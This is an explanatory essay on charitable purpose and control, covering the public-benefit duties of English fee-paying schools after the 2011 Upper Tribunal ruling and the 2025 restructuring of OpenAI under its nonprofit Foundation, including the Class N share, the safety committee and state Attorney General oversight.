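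Critics of private schools thought the Commission was asking too little. In 2008 an MP suggested to the Commission that such schools divided society by taking the best pupils. The Commission replied that these were matters of social policy and that it could look only at what each charity did (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Public Administration Minutes of Evidence*).

The Independent Schools Council (ISC), which represented about 1,270 schools, went to court over the guidance, arguing that the Commission had misread the law and was taking over decisions that belonged to governors. The Attorney General separately submitted questions about a hypothetical school. The Upper Tribunal, a court that hears charity and tax cases, dealt with both together in *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011).

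### Why a school may not exclude the poor

The judges found two separate requirements in the old cases. A charity's purpose must be good for the community, and the people who may benefit must be the public or a sufficient section of it. In 1950 the House of Lords had refused charitable status to a trust for educating the children of certain companies' employees, because the link with an employer made it a private arrangement. Ordinary schooling easily meets the first requirement, so the dispute was over whether families who can afford the fees are a sufficient section of the public.

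The Upper Tribunal held that a school is not a charity if its constitution admits only children whose families can pay the full cost. No previous case had decided the point, but judges had described charity since 1767 as extending to the poor as well as the rich. "Poor" here means unable to afford the service at full price, which covers many families on ordinary incomes. The judges thought a family that could pay only a quarter of a £12,500 fee might well qualify.

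Hardly any school has such a constitution. Charitable status depends on what a school was set up to do, so a school founded for all comers remains a charity even if it admits only fee-payers. In that case its governors would be breaking their duty, and a court could order them to comply. Strictly, an old endowed school has to do very little to remain a charity, but its governors have to do more to run it lawfully. Press reports in 2009 that schools might lose their status exaggerated the danger.

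### How much is enough

The tribunal held that some poor people must actually benefit from a school, and by more than a minimal or token amount. Admitting one poor child a year just to satisfy the Commission would not be enough. The tribunal rejected the ISC's argument that governors only had to consider what to do for families who could not pay.

A school must pass that low threshold, but doing so may not be enough. Governors must also ask what a trustee acting in the interests of the whole community would do in their school's circumstances. A school should generally do more if it has a large endowment or facilities at what the judges called the "luxury end of education".

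Beyond this, the tribunal left the decision to the governors. It rejected the Commission's test, which was whether the Commission or a court thought a school's provision was reasonable. A court can intervene if governors provide less than any reasonable trustee would, but above that minimum they may choose how much to give and in what form. Courts treat other trustees in much the same way, and judges are badly placed to set a school's budget. Still, the governors run institutions that depend on fees, and the families who might want a free place have no part in the decision.

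The tribunal raised a difficult objection to its own reasoning. A grant-making charity that spent 90 per cent of its income reimbursing the school fees of rich parents and 10 per cent on the poor would almost certainly be breaking its duty, yet a school may divide its places in a similar way. The judges answered that the grant-maker could just as easily help poor families, whereas a school has to fill most of its places with paying pupils to operate at all.

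That is true of most schools, but the governors' own decisions partly create the need for fees. The judges acknowledged that what a school can afford depends on its spending choices, such as whether to pay for smaller classes or scholarships. Governors who choose spending that only high fees can sustain may then cite those costs to explain why the school has so few free places.

The Attorney General's imaginary school was a day school in or near London with 70 new pupils a year and fees of £12,000. The tribunal would not give binding answers about it, but offered opinions.

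| What the school provides, apart from teaching its paying pupils | Tribunal's opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Governors are in breach of duty |
| Exam papers online, science lessons for 15 state pupils, interview coaching and free use of football pitches | Probably not enough |
| £200,000 a year for five years to a state-funded academy, and a senior teacher as one of its governors | Probably enough |
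| Free places for 1% of pupils | Not enough |
| Free places for 10% of pupils | Probably enough |
| Free places for 50% of pupils | Enough |

The judges declined to set a threshold between 1 and 10 per cent. They gave more credit for means-tested bursaries than for scholarships won by examination, since children from rich families might win all the scholarships. The Schools Inquiry Commission had taken the opposite view in 1868, when it refused to reserve free places for the poor. The judges gave no credit for letting local people use the sports hall, because it did not advance children's education.

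The Charity Commission welcomed the ruling and said that the tribunal had agreed with it on the key issues. The tribunal had agreed that poor people must benefit but ruled against the Commission on who decides how much, and the Commission withdrew its original guidance on fees.

### Who gets help with fees

The Independent Schools Council's *ISC Census and Annual Report 2026* recorded 526,611 pupils at the council's 1,455 member schools in January 2026. Nearly 35 per cent of the pupils received help with fees, worth £2.1 billion in total. That total includes £719 million from local authorities, mostly for children with special educational needs, and £107 million of public funding for nursery-age children. The schools themselves provided £1.1 billion, slightly more than half of which was not means-tested.

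| Help from the schools | Pupils | Share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Means-tested bursary covering all fees | 7,042 | 1.3% |
| Means-tested bursary covering more than half | 11,601 | 2.2% |
| Means-tested bursary covering half or less | 18,015 | 3.4% |
| Scholarship without a means test | 57,015 | 10.8% |
| Discount without a means test, for example for siblings or the children of staff | 72,911 | 13.8% |

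Including those who combined awards, 8,934 pupils paid nothing, or about one in 59. The Schools Inquiry Commission had suggested one free pupil in 40 for the better endowed schools, and the direct grant schools had to give free places to at least one pupil in four.

Full bursaries alone would put the average ISC school close to the 1 per cent that the tribunal thought too low. But partial bursaries and help for state schools also count, and some schools do far more or far less than the average. The figures also include for-profit schools, which have no duty to provide such help. Only 64 per cent of ISC schools are charities, though they teach 81 per cent of the pupils.

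The number of children receiving means-tested help has barely changed since the ISC gave its evidence to the tribunal. The ISC reported 36,750 children in 2009–10, at a cost of £255.5 million, although critics disputed how it had calculated the value. In 2026, 36,676 children received means-tested bursaries, at a cost of £516 million. Fees had risen nearly as fast as the value of the bursaries.

Multiplying the 2026 average fees by the number of pupils gives a full-price total of a little over £12 billion. Means-tested bursaries and scholarships came to about 4 per cent of that. The estimate is rough because the published averages leave out specialist schools for children with special needs, but it is close to the ISC's earlier figure of 3.6 per cent of fee income.

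Endowments can pay for only some of this. The ISC told the tribunal that few of its schools had substantial endowments. The others have to fund bursaries from donations, trading, or other parents' fees. This reverses the arrangement at Lyon's Harrow, where the founder's property paid for the free scholars and outsiders paid for themselves.

### What supports Lyon's foundation now

Harrow's *Report and Consolidated Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 August 2023* describes a much more complicated organisation. Besides its two schools, the corporation has three trading companies and controls a separate charity that raises money for buildings and bursaries. It also issued bonds to investors in 2019 and 2021. The governors expect the income from licensing Harrow's name overseas to go mainly on bursaries and work with other schools, so a poor boy's place at Harrow may depend partly on the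 fees parents pay at a school abroad.

The governors give their mission as "Improving the prospects of children and young people through educational opportunities." The first of their four stated aims is to provide a private education of very high quality, and the third concerns bursaries. The mission also covers John Lyon's Charity, whose grants go to children in nine London boroughs. Those grants should not count towards what the schools themselves must do, because John Lyon's Charity is a different charity and the tribunal's test applies to each school separately.

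Existing members of Harrow's corporation elect up to 23 of its 25 governors. The Lord Chief Justice nominates another, and the headmaster and teachers nominate the last. The people of the parish nominate none, so at Harrow the discretion that the tribunal gave to governors belongs to a body that largely chooses its own members.

### Partnerships and savings to the state

The schools also cite their partnerships with state schools, which, unlike bursaries, can help children who would never move to a private school. ISC members reported 9,985 partnership activities in 2025, including joint lessons, concerts, sports fixtures and help with university applications. More than two-fifths of the schools involved estimated that they had reached over 200 state pupils.

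The census counts activities but does not measure their cost or what pupils learned. A weekly physics class and a single football tournament might each count as one activity. The tribunal suspected that sharing lessons costs a school little. Charitable status cannot be the only reason schools do this work, since 73.5 per cent of ISC schools take part and only 64 per cent are charities.

The schools' other main argument is that they save public money, because the state would otherwise have to educate their pupils. The ISC told the tribunal that this saving, on about 440,000 children, far exceeded the schools' tax reliefs. The judges accepted that the argument had some merit but gave it very little weight, calling the benefit "highly speculative". The argument is also a weak one for charitable status, because a for-profit school saves the state just as much per pupil.

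The Education Review Group, critics who took part in the case, replied that private schools harm the state system by removing able pupils and making it harder for poorer children to get ahead. They also accused many schools of providing "gold-plated" education at a price most families could never pay. The tribunal found some evidence of luxury, though not at every school, and accepted that a large majority of families could not afford the fees. But it thought the political dispute was really about tax, and said only Parliament could settle it.

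### The tax changes of 2025

Before the 2006 Act, the ISC estimated that charitable status saved its schools £88 million a year, or roughly £90,000 for each charitable school. The main savings were relief from business rates (a tax on non-domestic property), exemption from tax on investment income, and tax relief on donations. Education was exempt from value added tax (VAT) whether or not the school was a charity, so VAT was not part of the saving.

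Labour won the 2024 election promising to charge VAT on private school fees and spend the proceeds on state education. The Finance Act 2025 imposed the tax at 20 per cent from January that year. From April, most charitable private schools in England also lost their relief from business rates.

Only the loss of rates relief made charitable status less valuable, because VAT raised the price of private schooling at charities and for-profit schools alike. Neither changed any school's purposes or reduced its governors' duties to the poor.

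Tes reported from the ISC's 2025 census that average fees rose by 1.8 per cent in the year to January 2025 excluding VAT, and by 22.6 per cent including it. They rose by 4.4 per cent before VAT over the following year. ISC schools had 29,940 fewer pupils in January 2026 than two years earlier, a fall of 5.4 per cent. Among schools that completed the census in both 2025 and 2026, pupil numbers fell by 3.8 per cent in the second year, and the number of boarders across all member schools fell by 8.2 per cent.

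VAT probably caused some of this, but the figures cannot show how much. The ISC also mentions changes in the size of age groups and, for some overseas families, greater difficulty getting work visas.

Means-tested help fell slightly, from £547 million in the *ISC Census 2025 main infographic* to £538.5 million a year later. Pupil numbers fell faster, and the ISC's membership changed, so this is weak evidence that VAT has made poor children lose their places. Still, a school that loses paying pupils has less to spend on free places. The 1907 grant paid schools more if they offered free places, whereas VAT is charged at the same rate however many free pupils a school has.

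Some of the strongest objections to the tax came from schools that charge very little. The UK Supreme Court's case summary for *Emmanuel School (Derby)* (2026) describes schools serving the Charedi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) community, where families are often large and poor and fees are typically under £100 a week. A Charedi boy and his father challenged the tax on human rights grounds, as did four evangelical Christian schools and some of their pupils and parents. The Charedi claimants wanted an exemption for schools charging less than £7,690 a year, according to Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal dismisses challenge to VAT on private school fees* (2026). The government had refused to make exceptions because they would reduce revenue, be unfair and be hard to administer.

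The High Court dismissed all the claims in June 2025, including others that the barristers' chambers 1COR says were brought on behalf of children with special educational needs. The Court of Appeal dismissed the two religious appeals in February 2026. The Supreme Court heard them on 1 and 2 December and has yet to rule. Its decision will concern the rights of these families and schools and will not change the public benefit requirement.

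Governors who think charitable status is not worth keeping cannot simply give it up and run the school as a private business, because the land, buildings and endowment would still have to serve the charity's purposes.

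## How does a nonprofit control OpenAI?

The governors of an English endowed school run the school themselves. OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, instead controls a separate company, OpenAI Group, which makes and sells ChatGPT. The Foundation owns a minority of the company's ordinary shares, but a special share lets it choose the company's directors. It would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

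### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI had no business side when it began. It was incorporated in December 2015 as a "non-stock corporation", according to the certificate it included in a registration with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017). This meant it had no shareholders and so, like Harrow, no owners to enrich. The purpose it registered in California was research to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, 2024). OpenAI now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outdo people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

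In 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that this was to help it scale up research and deployment, which required far more computing power than donations were paying for. Investors' returns from the subsidiary were capped. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the news site Transformer, gives the cap as 100 times the original stake, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

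The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Otherwise, the nonprofit's financial share was small, about 2 per cent according to a 2023 press report cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. The nonprofit's power to manage the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, gave it stronger protection. It also kept the right to govern AGI, and OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, its largest investor, did not cover AGI. Like John Lyon's rule about foreigners, these terms let outsiders bring in money on conditions meant to protect the original purpose.

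### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Some investors considered suing the directors. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

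The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI laboratory without its staff or Microsoft's computers. This is close to what resource dependence theory predicts. The directors may also have handled the dismissal badly, since they gave the staff almost no explanation, and employees who knew the reasons might have been less willing to leave. Either way, people outside the boardroom were able to reverse a decision that legally belonged to the board.

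### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 the press reported that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and OpenAI confirmed the plan that December. A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed a conventional company to raise enough capital, and that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded.

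Opponents thought money could not make up for the loss of control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, which is different from building it. A charity with that purpose needs a say in how AGI is developed, and grants to hospitals and schools would not give it one. The money on offer was also modest by OpenAI's standards. In January 2025, the press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation.

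Unlike most of the schools' drift, this was proposed openly. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General in April 2025. OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had already announced, on 5 May, that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a change that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes to prompting by the Attorneys General of Delaware and California.

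OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' returns. In September, OpenAI's chair said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged the old rights in the business for new shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

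### The Foundation's financial stake

*Our structure* lists who held OpenAI Group's shares when the deal closed. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

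All these holders' stakes rise in proportion to the company's value. If a $10 million investment grows to $1.5 billion, the investor now keeps all of it, whereas under a cap of 100 times the investment the nonprofit would have taken $500 million. In return, the nonprofit's share rose from about 2 per cent to 26 per cent. The nonprofit is probably better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if OpenAI makes the enormous profits the caps were designed for.

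Critics think the nonprofit gave up too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a case can be made for over $500 billion. Any such estimate depends on how likely enormous profits were and on the terms of the old profit caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the new terms unanimously, but outsiders cannot check its calculation either.

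The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it gets. OpenAI has not published how many shares this could be.

Suppose such a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10 each, and the holder takes its gain in shares instead of paying cash. If the market price is $9 when the warrant falls due, the holder gets nothing. If the price is $12.50, the holder gains $2.50 a share, or $250, which buys 20 shares. At $20, the gain is $1,000, which buys 50 shares. In general, a warrant over W shares with a set price K yields W(1 − K/P) shares at any market price P above K.

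The warrant already has a value, because the price might rise that far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. About a sixth of its wealth in OpenAI therefore came from the chance of very rapid growth. Not For Private Gain worry that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might be safer for the public. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents the link between the company's success and the charity's resources as an advantage, because the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy. Both can be true, since a charity that plans to give its money away still has a reason to want more.

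### The share that appoints directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N share. The holder of this share alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's certificate of incorporation authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share above 17,870,000,000 is presumably the Class N share.

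The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records conditions that OpenAI accepted for the restructuring, quotes several clauses of the certificate that protect the Class N share. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors, except for some issues of Class B shares, and to make any change that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Without these clauses, the company could make the Class N share worthless without changing it, by creating a rival share.

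Only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the certificate that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director too, so Transformer was slightly wrong to report that the Foundation alone has this power. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year and would need a second year to remove a majority. The Foundation would choose every replacement.

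The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote harder to win. Other shareholders hold 74 per cent of the shares. If every ordinary share counts equally and the Foundation votes against, its opponents need about 90 per cent of those other shares to reach two-thirds of the total. If the Foundation had no ordinary shares, they would need only 67 per cent.

The power to appoint directors protects the mission only if the people who use it put the mission first. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly appointing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N share would just protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by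 Elon Musk. Such a defence could still serve the charity, since a buyer might care less about the mission than the existing board does.

### How new shares dilute the stake

OpenAI raises money by selling new shares, which reduces the Foundation's percentage but not its number of shares. If new shares sold to other people make up a fraction x of the enlarged total, a 26 per cent stake becomes 26(1 − x) per cent. The holder of the Class N share still appoints every director.

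In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates the resulting dilution by assuming that the whole sum bought new shares. In that case x is 122/852, or 14.3 per cent, and the Foundation's stake falls to 22.3 per cent. The next two rows of the table add hypothetical sales, each starting from the stake in the row above.

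| Event | New shares as a fraction of the total (x) | Foundation's stake | Directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | – | 26% | All |
| Fundraising, March 2026 | 14.3% | 22.3% | All |
| Invented sale on the stock market | 10% | 20.0% | All |
| Invented later sales | 50% | 10.0% | All |

At the March valuation, 22.3 per cent of the company was worth about $190 billion, some $60 billion more than 26 per cent had been worth five months earlier.

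The Class N share prevents investors from outvoting the Foundation on appointments, but it does not reduce OpenAI's dependence on their money. Harrow's governors also kept their formal powers as fees outgrew the endowment.

### Selling the shares and keeping control

The Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N share, however many ordinary shares it owns. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. It describes this as a risk for investors, because the company's controlling body would not need to care about the share price.

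Selling the Foundation's shares in OpenAI might be better for the mission. The Foundation has to judge whether profitable products are safe, while it stands to receive a large part of the profits. If it sold its shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere, it would have an income that did not depend on OpenAI, much as Lyon's governors had rent from land. But it would lose the votes that help protect its chosen directors, and any future gains on the shares. Selling only some of the shares would be a compromise. The Foundation could not sell a stake of this size quickly without pushing down the price.

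Giving up the Class N share would be far more serious, and only the Foundation's board can decide to do it. The Foundation would lose the right to appoint directors, and the company would no longer need its approval to change the mission. The Attorney General of California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any material reduction in the share's rights.

### What the directors owe, and to whom

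The directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not specify how much weight each should get, and directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in that benefit. If the company neglected its public purpose, only shareholders could sue under these rules.

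OpenAI's old operating agreement required the mission to come before everything else. When the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first. The nonprofit could appoint these directors, but they would be legally bound to weigh profit against its mission.

The final terms met this objection only for decisions about safety and security. In those decisions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's own directors owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public. A person who sits on both boards therefore has to apply different rules depending on the decision and on which board is making it.

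| Decision | Who makes it | What they must consider |
|---|---|---|
| What to charge for ChatGPT | OpenAI Group's directors and managers | A balance of shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |
| Whether a new model is safe to release | OpenAI Group, subject to the Foundation's safety committee | The mission only |
| Who should be a director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board | The charity, its mission and the public |

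Few decisions fit into only one row. A launch date is a commercial matter, but it also determines how long staff have to test a model. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the mission-only rule does not clearly cover other subjects where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Similarly, a school's governors could have treated each new boarding house as a decision about buildings, although it also affected whom the school served.

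### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole organisation develops and releases AI models. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and it can stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

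The committee's power to refuse a release is more direct than the power to appoint directors that the Class N share provides. To stop a dangerous product through appointments, the Foundation would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. Harrow's governors had no comparable body to approve or reject each year's admissions.

The committee's authority over the company rests partly on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Under the memorandum, the contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, in line with its earlier practice. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026. Outsiders know the committee can stop a release, but not whether its approval is needed for, say, a plan to train a much more powerful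 model for internal use.

The committee also needs people who can judge the evidence. Under a second contract, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right is useful on paper, but the Foundation may rely on the company for the expertise it uses to check the company.

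Since the restructuring, OpenAI no longer reserves AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's access to the company's models now runs to 2032 and includes any AGI. Under the previous deal, Microsoft would have lost access if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The Foundation can still block a release on safety grounds, but it has lost a way to keep the technology out of commercial use for other reasons, such as concern that too few people would share in its benefits.

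### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI has begun preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June that the company had confidentially filed preliminary documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A confidential filing lets a company discuss a draft with the regulator before investors see it.

The planned listing date has since moved. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). By mid-September the company had ruled out 2026, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). The latest report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 1 December, gives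 the first half of 2027. It adds that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September the company had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

A listing would not in itself change the Class N share, and many listed companies have a special class of shares that keeps their founders in control. But companies often adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list, and OpenAI's underwriters or new investors might ask for different terms. Any change that particularly harmed the Class N holder would need the Foundation's written approval. As of September 2026 the company had not amended its certificate, and Not For Private Gain was asking it to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive the listing.

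Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose these arrangements fully before it sells shares. If the present terms stay in place, buyers will have a claim on OpenAI's profits and, with enough support, could remove some of its directors, but they will have no vote on the replacements.

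## Who can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to its purpose?

OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation, and in Delaware the Attorney General represents the people a charity exists to serve. The Delaware Department of Justice says that for OpenAI those people are "all of humanity". Hardly anyone can take the Foundation to court on their behalf except Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, where the Foundation has its headquarters.

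### Who may sue a charity

American law binds a charity's property to its stated purposes, much as English law does, but someone has to sue when the people in charge depart from them. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, explains who may do so in California. Until 1964 only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust there. The state's Supreme Court then allowed a lawsuit by some trustees of an osteopathic college whose fellow trustees wanted it to teach conventional medicine. The court thought it impractical to rely on the Attorney General alone. It reasoned that letting trustees sue would not expose charities to harassment by the general public, because trustees were few and were responsible for the charity's affairs.

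On that reasoning, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who believed the other directors were abandoning its mission could probably sue them in California. An OpenAI employee or a ChatGPT user would first have to show a special interest in the charity, beyond the interest everybody has.

It is less clear whether donors can sue. American courts traditionally did not let them unless they had kept some right over the gift. In 2005, however, a California appeal court let a donor sue over the failure of the University of California, Los Angeles, to hire anyone qualified for a professorship of heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, now includes the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it, but not every state follows the Restatement.

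It is also unsettled whether California's or Delaware's rules would govern a dispute about OpenAI's purpose. The coalition that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 raised the question. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) listed it among the arguments it would not address in detail.

### How an American charity can change its purpose

American courts can also apply cy-près, but on narrower grounds than the seven in the English statute. Under the Restatement, a court may redirect a charitable trust's property if the purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or if spending all the money on it would be wasteful. The Restatement has no general ground for a purpose that has merely stopped being "suitable and effective". The US also has no equivalent of the Charity Commission, which can make schemes without a court.

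A charity that is a corporation, as OpenAI's is, can also change by amending its purposes. An English charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to do this, while a Delaware nonprofit's directors can generally do it by their own vote and a filing with the state. The protection is a rule, well established in California, that property a charity already holds must still be used for the purposes for which the charity received it.

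The leading California case is Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger (1977). A charity in Los Angeles had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor districts. The Attorney General objected, and the appeal court held that a corporation set up to run a hospital had to keep running one, however useful the clinics might be. OpenAI's abandoned plan for the nonprofit to give up control in exchange for charitable funds was open to much the same objection.

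### What the two states obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring of October 2025, but they never formally approved it. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" and announced the commitments she had secured. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, Inc., as the charity was then called. The table sets out the main terms and the limits that the California memorandum places on them.

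| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limits in California's version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and must approve changes to the company's mission | Only while the Foundation holds the Class N share |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission | No end date, but no definition of "safety and security" |
| Safety committee | It stays with the Foundation and can halt the release of a model | The Foundation can change its powers after telling the Attorney General |
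| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, do not sit on the company's board | No minimum period of service |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the Class N share's rights or a headquarters outside California | A right to be told, with no veto |
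| Information | Meetings with a Foundation committee twice a year and with the company's senior managers every quarter, plus a public report each year | OpenAI helps to set the agenda for the meetings |

Delaware's announcement differs in a few places. It doesn't tie the Foundation's control to the Class N share. It promises notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which is broader than California's list, but doesn't specify how many days' notice. It also says the company will use the principles of the 2018 OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission, whereas California only requires the company to publish the Charter. This difference could matter because the Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first.

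Having separate directors is numerically the weakest of these protections, because the two of them cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board. They can still ask awkward questions and, if California's rule on trustees applies, sue. Most of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must have annual training on the duties they owe to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer with help from outside lawyers.

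California's 21-day deadline is short. Jennings took more than a year to review the original restructuring plan and its successor, from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025. But the 21 days do not start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. If he objects, he still has to persuade the Foundation to drop the proposal or ask a judge to stop it.

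Some of the clauses have little to do with benefiting humanity. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, and the memorandum's opening pages praise its jobs and its economic impact on the state. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Attorney General counts the company's staying in the state among the concessions he won. That is a natural aim for an official elected by Californians, but it means he is acting for one state as well as for all of humanity, and OpenAI can bargain with him by threatening to leave.

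### Who can enforce the terms, and when they lapse

Only the two signatories can enforce the memorandum, and they must take any dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no expiry date and also binds Bonta's successors, but the two sides can end it at any time by written agreement, and it does not require them to consult the public first. It specifies no penalty for a breach, so the usual remedy would presumably be a court order to comply.

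OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum. Where the memorandum says that the company "will" do something, such as publish a yearly report, the Foundation is making a promise about a business it controls. To enforce such a promise, an Attorney General would start with the Foundation, which would have to use its control to make the company comply.

If the Foundation gives up the Class N share, the memorandum's clauses on its control and approval rights lapse, while the others formally continue. The main safeguard would then be the Foundation directors' duty to the mission, which does not depend on the memorandum. Bonta or Jennings could argue in court that giving up control breached that duty.

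Two of the most important protections, the safety committee's right of approval and the Foundation's access to research and staff, are in separate contracts between the Foundation and the company. The Foundation is the obvious party to enforce them, but the same people make up most of both boards, so a majority of the Foundation's directors would have to decide to sue a company they also direct. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to send the Attorney General the contract on the safety committee and any material amendment. Bonta's office can therefore check terms that the public has not seen.

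Bonta's promise not to object was based on the assumptions that OpenAI had given accurate information, that it had left out no material fact, and that the terms were financially fair to the charity. If any of these proved false, he could argue that the promise no longer held. He also reserved all his other rights, so the memorandum does not stop him from suing over what OpenAI does with the new structure.

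### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and private donor, brought a dispute over OpenAI's purpose before a jury. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including the rent on its offices, and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he said he had given the money on two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI called the case baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

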